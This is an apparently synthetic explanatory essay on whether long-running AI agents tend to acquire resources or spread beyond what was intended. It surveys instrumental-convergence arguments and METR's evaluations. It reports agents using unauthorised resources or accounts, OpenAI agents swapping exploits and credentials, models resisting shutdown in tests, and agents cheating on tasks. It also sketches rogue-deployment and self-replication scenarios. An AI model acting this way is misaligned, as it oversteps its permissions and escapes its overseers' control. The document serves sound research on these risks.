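# How planning horizon, memory, tool use and failure recovery affect the risk that AI agents acquire resources or spread unintended

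## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it stops or someone stops it. Companies now run such agents for hours or days at a time, with notes, software tools and instructions to keep trying when something breaks. Some researchers argue that running agents this way makes two unwanted outcomes more likely. One is resource acquisition, in which an agent gains computing power, money, credentials, data or access beyond what its operators gave it. The other is proliferation, in which an agent's copies, helpers, running programs or files spread beyond where anyone intended.

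Suppose a hydrology group asks an agent to fit a flood model to forty years of river data, a job of about thirty hours. The group gives it a command line, a cloud account with a budget of $500 and a text file for notes. In the first hour the agent rents a machine and sets the run to save its state every twenty minutes, because a crash at hour twenty would otherwise lose all the earlier work. An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing what to do now. By hour eight the model's context (the text it can take into account at one time) is full, and the early steps drop out of it. The notes file is the agent's persistent memory, which is information that an agent stores and can read again after its context has gone or its session has ended. The agent reads the file to find out which settings it has tried and where the login details are. All of this is tool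 use, which means acting through software such as a command line, a browser, a payment account or a cloud service. At hour fourteen, the cloud provider refuses to rent out another machine because the account has reached its quota. The agent now needs failure recovery, which means noticing that a step has failed and finding another way to reach the same goal.

The agent could write to the group and wait, or carry on with a smaller machine and finish late. It could also come across a key to another team's account in a configuration file on the shared disk, use it, and finish on time. Its goal is the same at hour fourteen as it was at hour one, but now its tools reach the other account and sixteen hours of work still depend on getting a machine. If it then writes "use the second key when the quota runs out" in the notes file, every later session will start from that instruction.

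A real, much milder case occurred in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in early 2026. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the agent was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had a password for, but the account had run out of credits. The agent reasoned that only outputs would be scored, searched the web for someone offering a free AI model, and used that one.

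### From a chess robot to a test suite

The concern that AI agents might acquire resources or spread predates the agents themselves. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that any system that looks ahead to the consequences of its actions and picks the ones it expects to serve its goal would have "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example was a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. In the lecture version, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the robot also breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals resources. A later text on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), explains why. More computing power and more money (for chess books and tutors) would improve the robot's play,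 and if many copies are running, losing any one of them matters less.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea the name and wording that most people now use. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines instrumental convergence as the thesis that certain means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one an agent has for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because people can have reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information, cognitive self-enhancement and keeping one's options open as proposed convergent goals.

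Neither man had a system he could test. That changed in 2023, when OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, examine its new model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously and gather resources, a risk that OpenAI called speculative. The center's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. Its first public report came the same year, from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, and ARC Evals presented it as a pilot. The report introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation for a system that can do four things without help:

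- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own model and surrounding software on new machines and improve them;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

The last item is failure recovery, and the lack of it is roughly why the agents of 2023 failed. Four of them attempted twelve tasks and completed only the easiest. They often produced plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not get past the difficulties that came up along the way.

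### Agents, scaffolds and horizons

A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the loop. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues studied, the scaffold sent the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it could take. The model wrote some reasoning and then an action. The scaffold executed the action on a virtual machine and added the action and its outcome to the model's input for the next step. When that input grew too long, the simplest scaffold dropped the earliest actions. A more elaborate one let the model hand a task to a sub-agent, a new instance with an empty context. Two of the features at issue, memory and the ability to start helpers, therefore depend on the scaffold as much as on the model, and rewriting the scaffold can make the same model a more capable agent. Kinniment and colleagues therefore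 said that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a given model.

Definitions of "agent" vary widely. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose defining an agent as software that can create context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments. They rank systems by how much control has passed from people to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which function to run, then whether the program runs another step. At the highest level, which they object to, it writes and executes new code. An agent with an unrestricted command line is at or near the top of this ranking, because a command line runs whatever code the model writes.

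The planning horizon is different from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. An agent could finish an eight-hour task by choosing one sensible step at a time, with little regard for later steps, while a chess program looks many moves ahead but can't do office work. A rising time horizon is therefore only indirect evidence that agents plan further ahead.

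### Acquisition and spread

An agent that rents a server acquires a resource. The acquisition is authorised if it stays within what the people responsible for the agent and for the resource allow, and unauthorised if it goes further, so the action alone doesn't show which it is. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark of seven office-like tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to exceed its cloud budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline, and the shortcut is to use a higher-privilege account it was not assigned. Most versions of each task forbid the shortcut but some permit it, so the same command is a violation in some versions and allowed in others.

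An agent acquires resources for their own sake if compute or money is its final goal and it has no further use for either. The argument about long-running agents does not depend on agents like this. In Omohundro's example, a robot robs banks in order to play better chess. In practice, an observer would also struggle to distinguish an agent that hoards credits for their own sake from one that expects to need them later. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues sensibly score the type of action without attributing a cause to it.

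Proliferation covers four things that differ mainly in how hard they are to undo.

| What spreads | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy of a model and its scaffold | An agent installs a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, on a server it has rented | Finding every machine that holds a copy |
| A sub-agent | An agent starts ten more instances through the developer's paid interface | The developer or the account holder cuts off access |
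| A leftover process | A scheduled job or rented server keeps running after the task is over | Someone notices the process, or the bill |
| An artefact | A published software package, or a message that later agents read | Removing the file and whatever people or agents have already taken from it |

Only the first row covers self-replication, which is the narrowest kind of proliferation and demands the most skill. A note does nothing by itself, but an incident inside OpenAI in 2026 is evidence against treating artefacts as the most harmless kind. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), agents there discovered that they could leave messages for future agents, and a message board developed where they swapped exploits, credentials and strategies. Staff accidentally wiped the board while dealing with a server outage, but within two days the agents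 had found another way to communicate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment", which does not match the categories in the table. It means a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term covers unauthorised copies and sub-agents, even ones that never leave the developer's own machines, but not the stray package or the forgotten server.

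### What an agent can do, and why it did it

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure only capability, so when a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, and the run continued. In one run, the agent had to obtain a consenting student's password with a deceptive email, and it refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Those refusals are evidence about propensity, which the researchers deliberately excluded. *Instrumental Choices* measures propensity. It counts how often an agent takes a shortcut that the prompts do not suggest, even though the official routes work in all but one variant. An agent can score high on the first kind of test and low on the second.

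Propensity does not determine who is at fault for an act. In an accident, the agent tries to do what its operators want but gets it wrong, as when a clean-up script fails and a server stays on. In misuse, a person wants the bad result. That person may not be the agent's operator. Mitchell and colleagues describe hijacking, in which a malicious third party instructs someone else's agent to send out confidential information. Hijackers can also exploit an agent's memory. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents, including by planting instructions in material that the agents stored and later read back.

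A misaligned act is harder to define. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several definitions. Some define misalignment as having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as unintended behaviour that arises specifically from problems with a system's objectives. Carlsmith's definition is more useful for sorting incidents because it separates misalignment from incompetence. It also allows for degrees. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would count as misaligned. An agent that gives slightly too much weight to meeting a deadline and slightly too little to whose key it uses is misaligned in about this modest sense.

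### Three awkward cases

If an agent rents a second server, within budget, to finish sooner, it has acquired a resource in the everyday sense, but nothing unintended has happened, even if the choice surprises the operators. The acquisition would be unintended if the operators had said the budget was for something else, or if the server was in a country the data must not enter. A spending cap is a weak statement of permission because it limits how much the agent may spend but not what it may buy.

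If an agent finishes its work but leaves a scheduled job running, that counts as proliferation because something of the agent's is still active where nobody wants it, though this is probably an accident. The intent is harder to judge if the job restarts the agent whenever the machine reboots. Writing such a script was one of the twelve tasks in the 2023 suite, so the ability is not unusual. An agent might write the script to survive crashes during the run and then forget to delete it, or it might write it to continue after someone shuts it down. The file would be identical in both cases. An evaluator could tell them apart only from the agent's notes, its recorded reasoning or its behaviour in varied conditions, and the recorded reasoning may not be faithful.

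If a human orders an agent to copy itself to another machine and the agent succeeds, that is self-replication. It demonstrates capability but shows very little about propensity. Whether it counts as unintended depends on who gave the order. A researcher who owns both machines gets what she intended, while a thief who has stolen the weights is misusing them, against the intentions of the developer and perhaps of the second machine's owner. "Unintended" has to mean unintended by the people with authority over the agent and the machines, since otherwise any user could authorise anything. If the copy then makes further copies that no one ordered, that spread is unintended whoever gave the first order. The threshold in the 2023 report allows for theft. It does not require that a system be able to escape from its developer, since someone might leak or steal the weights first.

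### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for concern comes to four premises.

1. A longer planning horizon, persistent memory, tool use and failure recovery make long plans succeed more often.
2. Over long tasks, resources and continued operation are useful for most goals.
3. Agents therefore sometimes pursue them.
4. Training and permissions do not reliably prevent this.

So the chance of unintended acquisition or spread rises as agents gain these features.

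The first premise is nearly self-evident for work in general, and it is why developers build these features. It is less obvious that the gain carries over to unauthorised plans. Nobody tries to stop an agent from working on a flood model, but cloud providers look for fraud, and the other team may notice that its credits are disappearing.

Bostrom's reasons for the second premise depend on time. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, but a two-minute task gives it little reason to preserve itself. An agent could still have a use for more resources after finishing its task. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips, which could then go on using resources to check and recheck the count, as long as acquiring them had no downside and it had nothing more useful to do. He also said that acquiring resources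 isn't worthwhile when an agent has no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, or when rivals already hold them. A cloud account gives an agent an easy way to get resources and put them to use, so tool use makes the second premise more plausible for a present-day agent than for the same model in a chat window.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third premise, partly because an agent can decline to pursue something useful to it. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank. The dispute also arises because *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a decision-theoretic analysis by Gallow in which randomly chosen desires bias an agent toward pursuing such useful things but do not guarantee that it will. The premise claims only that agents sometimes do so. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found shortcut behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%)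 across ten models, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. This figure is not a rate of resource theft, because some of the tasks concern shutdown controls or hidden notes and others only nearby shortcuts. It does suggest that "sometimes" is about right for 2026 and that the frequency depends heavily on the model.

The usual evidence for the fourth premise is how developers train agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, training rewards models for solving the problem in front of them, or for convincing people that they have, by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents routinely attempted to cheat on its hardest tasks. Permissions are a separate, partial safeguard. An agent can ignore a written policy. A technical lock is much better, but an agent whose job requires creating servers needs an account that can create them.

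This conclusion is weaker than the one most of the philosophical literature discusses. Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad attacks, is about humanity permanently losing control of its future. The conclusion above is only that a probability rises, by an unspecified amount, and the harm might be no worse than an unexpected bill. Even so, the four premises do not quite establish this conclusion, because the same features can also lower the risk. A notes file can preserve the instruction never to touch another team's account, and an agent that recovers well from failure may find the permitted alternative before it tries the forbidden one. The argument needs the further assumption that these effects are smaller than the ones that raise the risk, which is an empirical question.

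Unintended acquisition or spread requires three things. The agent must have an opportunity, meaning a route within its reach to the resource or the other machine. It must make an attempt, and the attempt must succeed despite safeguards and bad luck. A feature can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, connecting an agent to a cloud account creates opportunity without making the agent more inclined to overstep.

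METR divides the same risk into means, motive and opportunity, but it uses "opportunity" differently. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards, which falls under success in the division above. In February and March 2026, METR applied this scheme to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

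## Instrumental convergence and its critics

Instrumental convergence belongs under motive, one of METR's three headings. Nobody tells the agent with the flood model to take another team's credits. An accident could explain a server that stays on after the job, but it wouldn't explain why an agent picks up a second key and uses it. The convergence thesis's explanation is that more computing power would help with the assignment. It explains spread in much the same way. A backup copy protects sixteen hours of work against a crash, and ten sub-agents may finish sooner than one.

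Omohundro stated the thesis more strongly than Bostrom, expecting sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have these drives unless someone counteracts them. His list includes acquiring resources, using them efficiently, self-protection, self-improvement and preserving the system's utility function, its measure of how good each outcome is. Bostrom similarly lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving cognition and technology, and acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* connects resources with survival, since an agent could turn them into extra hardware, backups and protection.

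Omohundro's proviso matters for present-day agents because developers train their models to respect instructions and permissions. His version therefore implies only that a model will have the drives wherever that training fails. Bostrom's version has no such proviso, but it is a claim about many agents and many goals, so a single agent that ignores resources doesn't refute it.

### Three claims in place of one

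Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Thorstad separates the two and adds a third claim, which he thinks the argument for existential catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: there are several things that would raise the chance of an agent's final goal being realized, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
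- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is the easiest to accept, though there is some dispute about what it means. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's wording measures promotion by the chance that the goal is realized. This suits a chess game, which an agent either wins or doesn't, but it suits a flood model less well, because a second machine might make the model slightly more accurate without affecting whether the agent finishes it.

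Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows why Goal Pursuit needs its own argument. Goal Realization is true of him, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals weighs them against each other, and a means that serves one may damage the rest. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same point about self-preservation. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve a particular goal, but we can't infer what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

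Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about degree. Thorstad notes that most people, himself included, hope to be paid monthly, but far fewer seek great power at serious expense to others, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

Thorstad argues that an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity only if it were extremely misaligned. It might treat humanity's disempowerment as much less bad than it is, which he calls catastrophic underweighting. Or it might value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss, which he calls rapid swamping. The usual evidence for misalignment comes from training experiments that went wrong on a small scale. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it learned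 to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such failures will occur and that some will escape detection, but he denies that any known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that the catastrophic claim requires.

### Does the weaker claim survive?

An agent can take another team's cloud credits without planning to disempower anyone. For small-scale unintended acquisition like this, it is enough that some agents sometimes pursue resources further than their operators allow. That is a weak form of Goal Pursuit, and much of Thorstad's case does not apply to it. He says that he may bend his own scruples from time to time, though not toss them aside. An agent that did this about as often as a fairly decent person would cause many incidents over millions of tasks.

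One of his examples of harmless misgeneralization is a small case of unintended acquisition. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well as the open chests. In an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this behaviour, because training had led the agent to value keys as an end rather than as a means to something else. So even if the convergence thesis were refuted, an agent could still take too much for other reasons.

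The bank example still applies on a small scale. An honest clerk won't take petty cash, even though that is a much smaller wrong than robbing a bank. The gain is much smaller too, so it doesn't necessarily outweigh the clerk's scruples. Thorstad's objection therefore leaves the weak form of Goal Pursuit possible but unproven. Whether it is true depends on how much weight particular models give to finishing a task and to staying within their permissions. Incidents in which agents overstepped their permissions without being told to are better evidence of those weights than any thought experiment.

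A different objection is that something useful may not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it and he would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the chance of success, the consequences of failure and the alternatives, as well as on how useful the thing would be. He gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to seek resources, because stopping to hoard them would delay the milk.

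People have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the thesis was supposed not to do. That is a fair point about an unknown superintelligence, but more is known about present-day agents. Becoming a billionaire takes decades, while copying a key out of a configuration file takes a few seconds. Gallow's objection is therefore strong where an agent would have to devise a fraud to pay for a server, but weak where the agent can already reach a server and the permitted route is slow. If this is right, tool use not only affects an agent's opportunities to acquire resources but also makes resources more worth pursuing, because they take less effort to get.

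### What random desires predict

Gallow then tests the thesis directly. He grants Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have any final goal, and imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Her desires assign a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds she likes better. Before the draw, every world has the same expected number, and how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value, given her own desires and beliefs. Gallow asks whether she is more likely to choose a given act than if every available act were equally likely.

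For a single choice between two acts, she isn't. Every set of desires that favours one act has a mirror image that favours the other, so the odds are even. With more acts to choose from, or with further choices to come, Gallow finds three biases:

- towards acts that leave less to chance;
- towards preserving her present desires;
- towards acts that allow her more choices later.

A small example shows the bias against chance. Suppose Sia can choose among three acts. One leads to a certain outcome, and each of the others is a coin toss between two outcomes. If how much she likes each outcome is drawn from the same bell curve, the certain outcome is the best option about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. This is because the value of a coin toss is the average of how much she likes its two outcomes, and averages tend to be closer to the middle. The certain outcome is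 therefore also the worst option about 37% of the time. The bias towards later choices can be larger. If one act leads to a single outcome and another lets her choose freely between two others, her favourite outcome is available through the second act two-thirds of the time.

Neither figure is close to a guarantee, and Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. More resources don't always give an agent more choices later. Stolen credits would give it more machines to choose from this afternoon but might leave it with no account tomorrow. Gallow admitted in *Instrumental Convergence?*, in a reply to readers of a draft, that he had no idea which bias would prevail in the decision under discussion. The bias towards preserving desires is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that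 instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. This dispute matters less for acquisition than for resistance to retraining, because an agent could take credits without caring whether it keeps its present goals.

In the same reply, Gallow identified his way of distributing probability over desires as the place to object, and it does look like the weakest part of the analysis. If Sia likes a world in which the flood model is accurate, she will presumably like a nearly identical world in which one more gauge on the river works. Real desires cluster in this way. The agents that companies run are even less like a random draw, because someone has given them a task and the people around them know what it is. If the task is to run a flood model, people can tell that the agent needs computing time without a theorem about all possible goals.

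This preserves the small-scale claim but removes part of the thesis's appeal, which was that it seemed to predict what an agent would do even when nobody knew its goals. Once the prediction depends on the task, predicting the agent's behavior requires knowing both the task and what else the agent cares about.

In *The Veto Variable*, Aaron Kingsley Clark tries another way around Gallow's analysis. He considers goals that take time to achieve, rather than goals drawn at random, and argues that being shut down early lowers the expected achievement of such a goal simply because of what the goal requires. His subject is human oversight, but the reasoning also applies to computing power, since an agent that needs a machine for sixteen more hours does worse without it. Clark concedes to Gallow that the argument establishes an incentive but not its strength, so it doesn't predict what an agent will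 do. If no available action is worth taking, the incentive won't change the agent's behavior.

He also limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and don't see being overruled as a useful correction. Such an agent has a reason to treat a refused quota request as an obstacle and look for another access key, while an agent that treats the refusal as information about what its operators want has a reason to write to them.

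### Power in a decision tree

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney gives the thesis a more general mathematical form and reaches a more favorable verdict on it. He models an agent's situation as a decision tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and a finite set of final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice point, and so fixes a probability for each outcome. Tarsney calls such a list of probabilities a lottery. He assumes the agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it picks the strategy whose lottery has the highest average value by its own utility function.

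The utility function is random in a weaker sense than Gallow's. Tarsney requires only three things of the distribution it comes from:

- swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is;
- every region of possible assignments has some probability;
- the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

A ranking of positions in the tree is weakly convergent if an agent with random utilities is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

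Power, for Tarsney, is the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. There are several ways to spell out "a wider range".

| Position A gives more power than position B if ... | How convergent the ranking is |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Strictly |
| B's lotteries all lie inside A's range, away from its edge | Absolutely |
| A offers more than B once one relabels the outcomes | Not strictly; A is at least as likely a choice |
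| B's lotteries, with the outcomes relabelled, all lie inside A's range, away from its edge | Strictly |

In one of the two simpler cases, A offers everything that B offers, so the agent can never do worse by choosing A, and for some utility functions it does better. In the other, A's range extends beyond B's in every direction, so the agent can take its favourite lottery from B and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others then strictly prefers A, and will accept at least a small risk of something bad to get it.

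Survival fits this picture fairly well. By doing nothing, a living agent can usually let happen what would have happened without it, so survival at least doesn't narrow the range of outcomes it can produce. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may widen that range in every direction, though he calls this link more tenuous. The link assumes that resources help with any goal.

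Gallow had anticipated results of this sort. He argued that if power is defined as an ability one can have without giving anything up, then of course it is worth having, but so are birthday candles on the same terms, and nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will carry birthday candles. Tarsney replies that idealized results can still be informative, like the theorem that free information never hurts an expected utility maximizer, even though information is almost never free. The two results seem compatible, because Tarsney shows what an agent would do about gains in power that close off no other options, while Gallow asks about choices in general, where most gains close off some.

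Tarsney agrees that real choices usually involve trade-offs, and he proves that these trade-offs limit what the thesis can predict. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers striking out, which is certain to satisfy it, to boosting, which has a 5/6 chance of doing so. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers boosting, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1/3 for striking out. Nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent it is. Tarsney concludes that no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent.

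In nearly all cases of unauthorized acquisition, the formal thesis makes no prediction, because the agent gains some lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) and loses others. Renting a second server with permission is close to pure gain. Taking another team's credits provides the same machine hours, but the agent risks discovery, a suspended account and perhaps a cancelled project. It faces these risks because the credits are off limits. Omohundro's chess robot, which acquires resources without regard for anyone else's safety, seems inevitable only if one ignores how other people would respond.

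Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because no expected utility maximizer prefers any other position to it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility. The thesis therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of getting such power, and relatively little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope to get it and pursuing it is risky.

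Tarsney has superhuman agents in mind, but the definition sets no minimum on how much of the world the outcomes must cover. If an agent's goals concern only one test machine, administrator rights on that machine may give it close to absolute power over every outcome relevant to those goals. The incentive to seek power would then be stronger in small closed environments than on the open internet, as long as the agent gives no weight to how people outside will respond when they find out. This extrapolates from Tarsney's result and would need to be tested.

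His framework also leaves out preferences about the agent's own conduct. An agent might dislike seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that someone who knows nothing about the agent should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency to seek power might survive. But people know more than that about commercial models, whose developers have spent months trying to instil particular aversions.

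Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Turner and colleagues that also relies on counting possible goals. He gives the example that he values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. The two values can be swapped on paper, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with them swapped. Listing more crimes he might have committed doesn't raise the risk either. The number of bad goals in a space of possible goals is therefore weak evidence of how often training produces one.

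### Understanding a limit and keeping it

If training matters more than counting, sceptics have a good argument based on what language models learn from training. The classic stories of convergence feature machines that take their goals absurdly literally. In an example from Stuart Russell that Thorstad quotes, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the whole biomedical literature within hours, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living human, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

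Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He draws on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), who argue that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal.

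This is a serious objection to the idea that an AI will take its instructions literally. A model that interprets "as quickly as possible" the way people normally mean it won't need a list of every atrocity to avoid. The objection also suggests that small cases are harder to judge. Any competent model can recognize that giving people cancer is wrong, but whether it may use a key on a shared disk depends on local facts that people in the office may dispute.

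An agent that understands a limit may still break it, though. Bank robbers, for example, generally know that robbery is illegal. Thorstad said he doesn't rob banks because he values the law. A chat with GPT-4o can show that a model recognizes a value, but not how much weight the model gives that value when keeping to it would mean failing a task. GPT-4o had no task to fail and no tools to misuse, so it lost nothing by refusing.

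Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a notice warned the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

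When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt made clear that the instruction held even if it interfered with the current task. It dropped to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Grok 4 probably understood the milder wording but gave the maths problems more weight, since it is hard to believe that it misunderstood two times out of three.

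Thorstad doesn't think these results support much worry about catastrophe, because they come from one study of one task that involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He also cites follow-up work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Resistance disappeared when the team explained to three leading models that continuing to run the command was how to shut themselves down. It also disappeared when the team gave the models the reason for the request, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

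Both sides can cite these results. Much of the apparent defiance was confusion about which instruction took priority, as sceptics would expect, and clearer instructions removed it. But operators don't usually write instructions that carefully. Someone who gives an agent a budget and a deadline rarely says which takes priority, and almost never says what to do with an access key it happens to find. The tests also measured whether a model would allow itself to be stopped, not whether it would take resources. They support the claim that understanding an instruction isn't always enough to make a model follow it, but they don't measure how often an agent that understands a limit on resources will break it.

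### Features to manage

Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that because instrumental goals persist, people should manage them as features of AI systems rather than hope to eliminate them like bugs. He draws on Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be the case for a given end to come about. For example, bricks do not form a house by nature, but anyone who wants a house needs bricks and beams in a certain arrangement.

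Fourie thinks that an AI system has no ends by nature and that people impose ends on it through design, training and deployment. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for its end, even though nobody specified that as a goal. He adds that other unwanted behaviour arises by accident, when a training history, a user's request and some quirk of the infrastructure combine.

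This argument is conceptual, with no experiments to support it, and "necessary" is too strong for many of the cases that matter. The agent with the flood model doesn't need a second machine at hour fourteen. It could finish late on a smaller one, and Gallow argues that an agent compares the downsides of such alternatives. Even when an agent needs a resource to achieve its goal, it doesn't have to take it without permission, because it can ask for permission or leave the goal unachieved.

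Fourie's practical advice is more convincing than his metaphysics. If what an agent pursues depends on its task, its surroundings and how easy each route is, then people can change all of these without first settling what the agent ultimately values. They can put the second key somewhere the agent can't read it, or make the request for more quota quick to answer. Fourie himself suggests limiting the actions open to the system and, in the short term, shortening its effective planning horizon, so that it has less need for resources and self-preservation. But an agent that didn't plan as far ahead as hour twenty would be a poor choice for a thirty-hour job, because such planning is also why an agent saves the state of the run every twenty minutes.

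## Planning horizon

Fourie's advice to shorten an agent's planning horizon could mean several different changes, because people use the word "horizon" for at least four quantities.

| Horizon | What it is | In the flood-model job |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the agent considers consequences when it chooses | In the first hour it prepares for a crash at hour twenty |
| Run length | How long the agent works before it stops or someone stops it | Thirty hours |
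| Training episode length | How long each attempt lasted when the model was learning from rewards | Perhaps an hour of coding, repeated many thousands of times |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | A score the model earned on other tasks before the job began |

The argument that AI agents will acquire resources depends on their planning horizon, or how far ahead they plan, since an agent that ignores hour twenty has no reason to gather anything for it. The planning horizon can differ from both how long an agent runs and how long its training episodes were. A script that restarts a crashed server can run for years without looking ahead, and a model trained on one-hour episodes can work for thirty hours if its scaffold keeps calling it. Nobody measures the planning horizon directly, so people often cite run time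 or episode length instead.

### What METR measures

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and times them. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

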